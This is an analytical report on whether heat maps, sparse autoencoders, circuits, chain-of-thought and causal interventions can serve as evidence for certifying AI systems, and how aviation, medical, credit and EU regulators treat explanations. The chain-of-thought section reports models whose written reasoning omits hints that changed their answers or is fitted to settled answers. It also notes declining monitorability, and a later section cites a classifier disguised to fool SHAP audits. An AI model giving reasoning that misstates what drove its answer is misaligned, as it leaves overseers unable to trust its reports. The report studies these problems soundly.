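Looking through heat maps one by one is slow, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts them automatically. It calculates a heat map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to the same size, links each one to its most similar neighbours, and looks for clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four ways of recognising a horse: by the horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

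SpRAy then found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network needs square inputs, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding is usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and had not noticed the fault.

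The aeroplane case is a better answer to the 2022 study than the horse case, because it shows that software can find an unsuspected and barely visible fault by comparing many heat maps. It also supports the study's pessimistic conclusion about people, since experts looking for this kind of fault missed it. Neither case provides a detection rate, because researchers publish the faults that heat maps helped them find, and nobody can count the ones that heat maps missed.

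### From the tested models to a new one

Published validation results don't carry over well to new cases, which limits their use to a certifier. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that users have to choose a faithfulness metric's settings anew for each dataset, so scores from different datasets can't be compared. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests, but it was the best of four methods at highlighting a known hospital tag and the worst at showing any difference between faulty and sound networks when the tag was absent.

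Planted faults are also more extreme than many real ones. In the 2022 study, every faulty network followed the artefact more than 85% of the time and every sound one less than 10% of the time. A real runway detector might use both the runway and the approach lights, and fail only when haze hides part of the runway and the lights are off. Tests on networks at these extremes don't show what a heat map would look like for a network in between. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world use, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models to make the tests more realistic.

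Applicants could instead run planted-fault tests on copies of their own system, which would at least keep the task, the images and the network's design the same. Suppose an applicant trains 20 faulty copies of its runway detector, and reviewers who don't know the faults find all 20 from the heat maps. If the reviewers' true detection rate is p, the probability of finding all 20 is p²⁰, which is below 5% when p is less than about 0.86. The applicant could therefore claim with 95% confidence that reviewers detect at least 86% of such faults. The certifier would also need the reviewers' false-alarm rate on sound copies to calculate a likelihood ratio.

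The claim would apply only to the kinds of fault the applicant thought to plant. Someone testing the aeroplane classifier might have planted tags, stripes and blue skies, but probably would not have thought of the padding, which the developers had added for technical reasons.

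## Do newer interpretability methods and models' own explanations pass the same tests?

Newer interpretability methods and models' own explanations mostly fail the same tests, although methods that test a prediction by changing something inside the network do better. Attribution scores leave out everything that happens between a model's input and its output. For large language models, researchers have built tools that describe the network's internal activity, and the models can also write out reasons for their answers. A certifier can apply the earlier tests for heat maps to both kinds of explanation, checking whether they depend on what the model learned, whether a different explanation would fit equally well, and whether they report what the model computed.

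### Splitting a network's activity into features

At each layer, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of the numbers) and using only a few directions at a time.

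A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a list of activations x from a few ingredients:

x ≈ b + Σ zⱼ · dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction that stays the same for every word, zⱼ is how strongly that direction is present in this word, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The second term pushes most of the zⱼ to zero, so that each word uses only a few directions, or features. An autoencoder typically has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has numbers.

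To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages in which its zⱼ is largest. They have found features for legal terminology and DNA sequences in small language models this way. Since there are often tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes the descriptions. A common score measures how well a language model, given only the description, can tell which words in a set of passages activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect description scores 1.

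### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the weight randomisation test to these features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In the largest model, the feature descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. The random copies scored lower in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell to near chance when they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word.

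The descriptions may well be correct in both cases. A random network's activations still depend on which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "contract", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, not whether training produced the feature.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features of the random copies kept responding to one word or a few. If an applicant claims that its network has learned an abstract concept, features that respond to a wider range of words are better evidence than a high description score.

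Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In some versions they froze the directions dⱼ at random values, and in others the part that determines which words activate each feature. Most of their experiments used a language model with two billion weights.

| What the score measures | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
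|---|---|---|
| How closely the features rebuild the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well features pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One version of these partly random autoencoders can learn rough approximations of real concepts. In this version, each direction could turn during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any given concept, so a 37-degree turn towards the concept raises the cosine between them to about 0.6. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the four scores than against autoencoders.

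Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and told the autoencoders how many features to look for. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs scored about 0.71 for rebuilding the activations. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The rare features matter most for certification because there is little test data for rare conditions.

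*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant brain responses from standard software. The paper recommends the same control for every interpretability method, which is to run it on randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

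With 20 copies, a trained network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. For the location of places, the later layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat their random counterparts. An applicant who compares a probe only with guessing will therefore often overstate what the network has learned. Even a probe that passes shows only what the activations contain, and the network may never use that information.

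### Whether a circuit is the only one that fits

Features and probes describe the activity at particular places in a network, but not how the network combines it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that researchers use circuits to describe how it is combined. A circuit is a set of connected components, spanning several layers, that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually find one by switching off connections and keeping those the behaviour needs. Circuits seem to come closer to traceability than anything else in this field, because they link a behaviour to particular components.

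Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They repeated this with other logic functions and network sizes and never found a network with exactly one explanation. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so networks that use their capacity more fully may be less ambiguous.

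Toy networks are easy to search exhaustively but may not resemble language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station when Tom handed the ticket to", where the answer is "Anna". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them.

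Chen and colleagues say this is close to the overlap expected by chance, but their figures suggest that the circuits share more than that. GPT-2 has about 32,500 such connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. All the circuits from 20 searches with the penalty had 11 connections in common, whereas 20 random selections would be expected to share practically none. When Chen and colleagues kept only a shared core of 11 connections, GPT-2 still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

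They then reduced the core to three connections, which alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Without the core, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they found one for each of its two sentence patterns. Which components count as essential thus depends on how the researcher defines the task.

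*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It traced how four language models represent whether something is alive, and ranked the connections by importance. Disrupting the top 20 left less than 10% of the behaviour in every model. A few connections may therefore be necessary for a behaviour even if many circuits are sufficient for it.

A certifier often needs to rule something out, for example that a runway detector relies on approach lights. A circuit that reproduces every output without using the lights can't rule this out if another circuit that uses the lights also reproduces every output. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour, but not for a certifier who needs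 to rule something out.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The answer need not depend on these steps, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it, because the model computes each word from all the text so far, including the question. A model can also write steps to fit an answer that is already settled. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produced examples of this by giving models the correct answer and asking for clear, convincing reasoning that led to it.

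The usual measurement plants a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) starts from questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. It then calculates

faithfulness = (answers the hint changed, with reasoning that admits its influence) / (all answers the hint changed)

If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning for 10 of them mentions its influence, the score is 20%. A second language model judges whether the reasoning mentions this influence, so that model's errors also affect the score.

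Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the study as finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies found that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones but still not entirely faithful, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports.

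If a model mentions an improper hint only 20% of the time when the hint influenced its answer, then reasoning that mentions no hint is very weak evidence that none had an influence. The probability of no mention is about 1 if there was no influence and 0.8 if there was, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. A mention is much more informative, because a model is unlikely to mention a hint that played no part. Written reasoning can therefore help an auditor find faults, but it gives little assurance that there are none.

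The hint test covers only influences the tester thought of. Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they delete half the steps, those steps probably did not determine it. If it stays the same after they insert a mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the reasoning and corrected the error.

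*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but can be "performative" when the model keeps writing long after settling on an answer. An applicant could therefore have better grounds for trusting the reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Reasoning can be accurate but omit the factor the overseer needs. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable.

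*Position* (2026), a paper on the self-consistency of language models, describes a test that suits certification better because it uses a model's written reasons to predict its decisions. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's debt as the decisive reason. The tester lowers the debt, changes nothing else in the file and runs the model again. If it still refuses, debt was not decisive. The paper also suggests training models on such checks, which could make their reasons more accurate, but a certifier would then need to test on cases unlike those used in training.

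### Interventions that check a prediction

The same principle is the main argument for causal methods, which change something inside a network and observe the result. The claim that a group of neurons carries particular information can be tested because altering those neurons should change the answer in a particular way, whereas a heat map that highlights the runway implies no definite prediction that could fail.

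Switching off parts of a model is often not enough to single out one explanation of its behavior. *Dead Salmons* demonstrates this with a network of two redundant units. A runway detector could have the same problem if one unit responds to the runway, the other responds to the approach lights, and the detector reports a runway when either is on. If the runway and lights always appear together in the real images, switching off the lights unit changes no output on those images, so the runway unit looks like a complete explanation. Switching off the runway unit makes the lights unit look equally complete, and preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size.

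If the researchers force the lights unit on for an image with neither runway nor lights, the detector reports a runway. The circuit containing only the runway unit predicts that it won't, and only the circuit with both units predicts every result. Here the researchers knew which intervention would distinguish the explanations, but *Dead Salmons* calls finding such interventions in larger networks an open problem. Forcing a unit on can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so the result may describe a state that doesn't occur in service.

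In a recent example from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what this result establishes.

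Yavuz built similar riddles for three much smaller models. To answer one, a model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their values with the ones they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 riddles, but never did so when Yavuz overwrote 12 random neurons. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map because the intervention pushed the answer towards a specific alternative that Yavuz had named beforehand.

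The specific neurons matter less than the demonstration suggests. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Overwriting the group with values from an unrelated riddle also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption alone.

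Yavuz's experiment on capital cities exposed a weakness in Goodfire's control, which compares selected neurons with random ones. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This made the selected neurons appear to hold knowledge about capitals, but replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be active, and Yavuz found no evidence that they contained information about specific capitals such as Paris.

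Yavuz chose the neurons for their effect on one wording of each riddle, so other wordings are a fairer test. The effects carried over to rephrasings but were much weaker on other riddles. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence about the question it was run on, but an applicant would have to repeat it across the range of inputs the system will receive.

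## What do certifiers and regulators accept explanations for?

Regulators mostly accept explanations as information for the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. They base approval on test results, records of the training data and limits on how the system may operate. No published approval appears to have relied on attribution scores, but applicants' files are largely confidential, and some may include heat maps as supporting material.

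Explanations that a company owes are different from evidence that it offers. A lender that refuses a loan owes the borrower reasons for that one decision. A lender that files SHAP scores to show that its model treats men and women alike is offering evidence for a claim that covers decisions the model has yet to make. The same scores can be good enough for the borrower but useless as evidence for the claim, as the loan model's SHAP scores were for any claim about debt.

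### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required explainability before it had ordinary rules on it. Applicants had proposed systems that contained trained neural networks, and EASA found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not deal adequately with explainability. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs with features the existing rules don't cover. In it, EASA told applicants to meet the objectives in one of its concept papers.

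*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches from the point of view of three manufacturers. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. It distinguishes operational explainability, for pilots and air traffic controllers, from development explainability, for engineers and auditors. Applications must give their users operational explanations, whereas development explanations could serve as certification evidence.

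Bezzecchi and colleagues list heat maps among the techniques for vision systems. They use the word "reliable" in describing the requirement but don't give a measure of how reliable a heat map has to be. EASA is much more specific about performance. An applicant must choose suitable metrics and validate the model on independent data, and one objective is to set numerical bounds on how well the model will perform on new inputs. If an applicant can't fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

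Under this scheme, a development team could reasonably file heat maps to show that it had looked for faults, such as a runway detector's reliance on approach lights. The same heat maps give little support to the much stronger claim that the detector has no such fault.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants. The assurance questions cover how the applicant selected its data and verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness. EASA puts explanations under the human role, together with alerts, training and the means of overriding the system. The list is a starting point for early discussions, not a rule, but the grouping suggests that EASA sees explanations mainly as part of the interface.

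The same paper has a principle for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which means establishing that its output can be trusted. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Attribution software isn't usually AI-based itself, but the principle applies well to it. The heat map that highlighted the text in the corner of the horse photographs needed no qualification, because the researchers then removed the text and ran the classifier again. A certifier who relied on a heat map without such an experiment would need evidence that the software's output was right, but nobody knows what the right heat map for a trained network is.

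EASA's AI rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements the notice covers and reports that a second notice will connect the new framework to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third version of its concept paper, which adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

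For now, EASA does not intend to accept trained components at the two highest assurance levels, where the missing link between requirements and code matters most. An applicant therefore couldn't yet use explanations to make up for that missing link at those levels, however good the explanations were.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, and none of them concerns the reliability of explanation methods. The closest is a warning against treating AI as a person. Responsibility stays with the designers and developers, and certification will require them to show that the system's decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee those decisions. Attribution scores don't trace a decision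 to a requirement, as the comparison with DO-178C traceability showed. An applicant might satisfy the second condition through human oversight, without explaining anything.

The best-documented case under the FAA's approach is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins submitted three kinds of information:

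- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- the training data, how Collins had collected and curated them, and the training process
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The list does not include attribution scores. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. An issue paper settles how an applicant can meet the rules on a novel point. The approval covers the method of showing compliance, not a finished product.

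Collins also deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The algorithm that the network replaces presumably gives testers the right answer for any input. No such algorithm exists for a runway detector, so its designers would have a stronger motive to offer explanations.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with explanation tools more directly than either aviation regulator. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when a medical device contains an AI model. FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation" and has put the final version on the B-list of its device guidance agenda. Even final guidance of this kind only makes recommendations.

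According to the draft, explainability tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but they "could also significantly mislead users" unless the manufacturer designs them well and validates them for their intended users. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to test them. It discusses the tools as a possible part of the user interface, so the explanations are for doctors or patients, and the tests are meant to show that these users understand them.

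FDA also acknowledges that, for some deep networks, it may not be feasible to give users a complete understanding of a recommendation, even with full information about the inputs, nodes and weights. Users may then be unable to check whether the recommendation is appropriate. FDA expects checking to be harder when users have little training in interpreting models, have to act urgently, or face a model that changes through updates or has no evident biological mechanism. FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

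The evidence for approval comes from elsewhere. For a diagnostic device, the central evidence is a study of its accuracy, compared with a clinician, another validated device or standard care on the same patients. FDA wants the manufacturer to fix the study plan in advance and to keep the test data from the developers. For a device that gives a yes-or-no answer, it lists the likelihood ratio as one suitable measure:

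LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A certifier needs this same quantity for an explanation. In a diagnostic test, the evidence is a positive result and the claim is that the patient has the disease.

A manufacturer could evaluate a heat map in the same way if it made a testable claim, such as that the heat map helps doctors notice when the device is wrong. In a hypothetical study, doctors without the heat map reject 45% of the device's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 3. With the heat map, they reject 60% of the wrong answers and still 15% of the right ones, which raises the ratio to 4. With enough doctors and cases, this would be good evidence for the claim.

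Evidence that a heat map helps its users would not be evidence that it is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. An unfaithful explanation can therefore meet the FDA's request for validation, as long as it helps its users. This seems acceptable for a feature of the interface, but a reviewer should not treat the validated heat map as proof that the model bases its output on the tumour.

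### Credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that this duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, and that a lender has no defence if its model is too complex for it to identify the reasons accurately.

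According to an endnote, post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". None of these regulators has come closer to asking for proof of faithfulness.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2023 circular on the same kind of notice. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the guidance that applied this requirement to LIME and SHAP. The official interpretations of the regulation, as the bureau quoted them in 2022, require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and do not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

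A lender's duty to explain a decision is narrower than what a certifier needs, because the lender must name the factors but "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". SHAP scores look well suited to this duty, since they rank the factors behind a single decision. But the ranking depends on the baseline, and the regulation's official commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with either all applicants or only those who barely passed.

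Suppose the lender with the formula 2·income − debt refuses anyone who scores below 3. An applicant with income 2 and debt 2 scores 2 and is turned down.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Score for income | Score for debt | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Debt too high |
| Applicants who only just passed | 2.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Income too low |

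Both reasons are accurate, and either would be useful to the applicant. But a lender can get whichever one it prefers by choosing the comparison group.

*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a policy letter from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, treats lenders' discretion over explanations as a central problem. Lenders can choose explanations that shift responsibility onto borrowers, or settings that reduce the apparent influence of a sensitive attribute. They have this freedom even if they don't intend to mislead. The letter concludes that post-hoc explanations can help consumers learn and contest decisions but are unreliable as the sole basis for accountability.

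Bauer and colleagues propose two reports. Consumers would get an explanation of the decision about them, including realistic changes that would have altered it and a clear statement of the explanation's limits. Supervisors would get information about the whole model, including which features it relies on overall, how stable the explanations are, and measures of fairness. Accredited intermediaries would prepare both reports using standard methods. They could not also advise the same client on designing its model, and they would face extra scrutiny if they depended on a few large clients for income.

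A standard method would stop lenders from picking the most flattering settings, but they could still pick the most flattering model. The fairness measures are probably the most useful part of the supervisors' report, because they describe the model's decisions directly.

Supervisors need more than attribution scores, because these cover only the inputs a model has. Cickovic and Serafino discuss the 2019 Apple Card case in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an explicit input, so no attribution method could have given it a score. Other inputs may carry the same information, and a supervisor with only the scores would have to guess which ones.

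Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank's model review division but give their own views, also tested how well explanations identify the important features. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots and a method that shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. They repeated this 500 times.

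When features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. When features were correlated, the median rank correlation fell, typically to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

The experiment doesn't distinguish bad explanations from faithful explanations of models that learned something other than the true weights. A random forest trained on correlated features may use a weak feature in place of a strong one, and an explanation that reported this would be faithful to the forest but score badly. The cause hardly matters to a bank that wants to know what drives defaults, since the ranking is wrong either way. It does matter to a supervisor who wants to know what the model does, and for that purpose the results are weaker evidence against the methods than they first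 appear.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend examining how a model's output responds to structured "what if" changes in its inputs, rather than relying mainly on attribution to understand it. They mention versions of SHAP that account for correlated inputs, but consider them too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties of both kinds. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use, so both articles affect the lender. The technical documentation, by contrast, is evidence for the authorities.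 It must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and the relevance of its parameters, and include test results.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13 and the documentation duties, so the postponement may not cover it in the same way.

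Lawyers could conclude that attribution scores satisfy these provisions. Article 13 requires enough transparency to use the output properly, which is less than a full account of the model. For example, a bank clerk who sees that debt lowered an applicant's credit score can ask whether the debt figure is correct. Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision, and a ranked list of factors seems to supply them. On this reading, attribution scores would be enough if they came with their baseline and limits.

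On the stricter reading, an explanation isn't meaningful if an equally defensible setting would have produced a different one. Günther and colleagues doubt that local post-hoc explanations could suit regulation at all, which supports this reading. The applicant in the table above might reasonably object to hearing only about debt when the other comparison would have identified income as the reason. Bauer and colleagues note that current regimes don't specify what counts as a sufficient explanation or how to verify that it is faithful, so the wording alone won't settle the dispute.

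The permissive reading seems more plausible for Articles 13 and 86, because they are meant to help people use or challenge an output, and an imperfect explanation can do that. It is less plausible for the technical documentation, which authorities use to judge how the system will behave. An average of SHAP scores might illustrate the "relevance" of the inputs, but the test results are the main evidence for that judgement.

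The stricter reading is also hard to follow in practice. To calculate SHAP scores that an outsider could check, a lender needs reference data, usually records of real customers. Bauer and colleagues point out that data protection law may restrict reusing such records for a new purpose. A lender that fears breaking one law to satisfy another may disclose as little as it can or switch to a simpler model. Bauer and colleagues see the switch as partly a drawback, because a simpler model may price loans less accurately and exclude borrowers with short credit histories.

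## What would make an explanation acceptable as evidence?

How strong an explanation must be depends on what the applicant wants it to establish. It can be a lead that prompts someone to run a test, support for a claim that other evidence already makes probable, or the main ground for a claim that nothing else supports. A certifier can accept a much weaker explanation as a lead than as the main ground, because a bad lead wastes one test, while relying mainly on a bad explanation can put a faulty system into service.

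### Why a clean explanation proves less than a suspicious one

Suppose an applicant claims that its model ignores race, but a SHAP explanation ranks race first for one defendant. An auditor can change the race in that record, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the decision changes, the model uses race. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether SHAP was reliable, just as the conclusion about the horse photographs didn't depend on the quality of the heat map.

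If race gets a score near zero instead, no single experiment can confirm that race has little effect on the model's output, because that claim covers every record the model could receive.

We can put numbers on this. Assume that the certifier starts out 50% sure that the model ignores race, and call an explanation clean if race does not rank first. Assume also that a clean explanation appears 95% of the time if the model ignores race and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After one clean explanation, the certifier's belief should be

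(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90

The 10% is optimistic if the applicant might have manipulated the model. When Slack and colleagues disguised a classifier that decided by race alone, 84% of its SHAP explanations on the COMPAS data were clean. The table replaces the 10% with this measured figure. The 50%, 95% and 10% are assumptions.

| If the model uses race, a clean explanation appears | Belief that it ignores race, after a clean explanation | Belief that it uses race, after a suspicious explanation |
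|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% | 95% |
| 84% of the time | 53% | 76% |

Manipulation makes a clean explanation almost worthless as evidence, but a suspicious one still raises the certifier's belief that the model uses race from 50% to 76%, so the experiment is worth running. The second row assumes that every model that uses race is disguised. If the certifier thinks only one in five is, a clean explanation raises the belief that the model does not use race to 79%.

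A clean explanation might be used to support tests that have already made the certifier 95% sure. It would raise that confidence to 99.4% with the optimistic figure and to 95.6% with the manipulated figure. Both calculations assume that the explanation and the tests fail independently, which is doubtful if the applicant produced both from the same images and every runway in them has approach lights.

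An explanation used as the main ground for certification has to meet a much higher standard. For one clean explanation to raise a certifier's confidence that a model is sound from 50% to 99.9%, the certifier would need to know that fewer than about one in a thousand faulty models would produce a clean explanation. To show this with 95% confidence, an applicant would have to build about 3,150 faulty models and find the fault in every one.

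### The case for explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on those reasons. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.

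Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments that support this. In one, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had heat maps. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another, by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

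The evidence is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also report experiments in which explanations made people defer to the system more or made the human-AI team less accurate. In one experiment, explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. Hatherley and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by showing several explanations at once, or by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the system's.

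The comparison with human experts is a fair defence of explanations in clinical care. It is less helpful for certification, because the authorities that license doctors and pilots examine what candidates can do and don't rely on how well they explain themselves. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about what the change would do to the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but the decision would stay the same if money became available. Such a justification doesn't help a certifier, who wants to know what the system will do in conditions it hasn't encountered yet.

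Wang and Yin's result is more relevant to a certifier, because it concerns predictions. An applicant could give reviewers a set of explanations, ask them to predict the model's outputs for new inputs, and compare their error rate with that of reviewers who saw only outputs. If the explanations cut the error rate a lot, they contain information about the model's behaviour, at least for inputs like those in the trial. The explanations of the heart-disease model described earlier would probably fail this trial for some patients.

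Vinuesa and colleagues make a broader case from engineering. Their best example is a control system for reducing drag in a turbulent flow. Engineers used SHAP to find the structures in the flow that mattered most, then rewarded the system for acting on them. This worked better than rewarding it directly for lower drag. The explanation was a very productive lead because the engineers could measure the drag afterwards.

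Vinuesa and colleagues propose three uses of explanations in certification. Engineers would compare the explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws, watch how they change under unusual or extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. Together, these checks would give regulators an audit trail like the one engineers already produce for numerical simulations.

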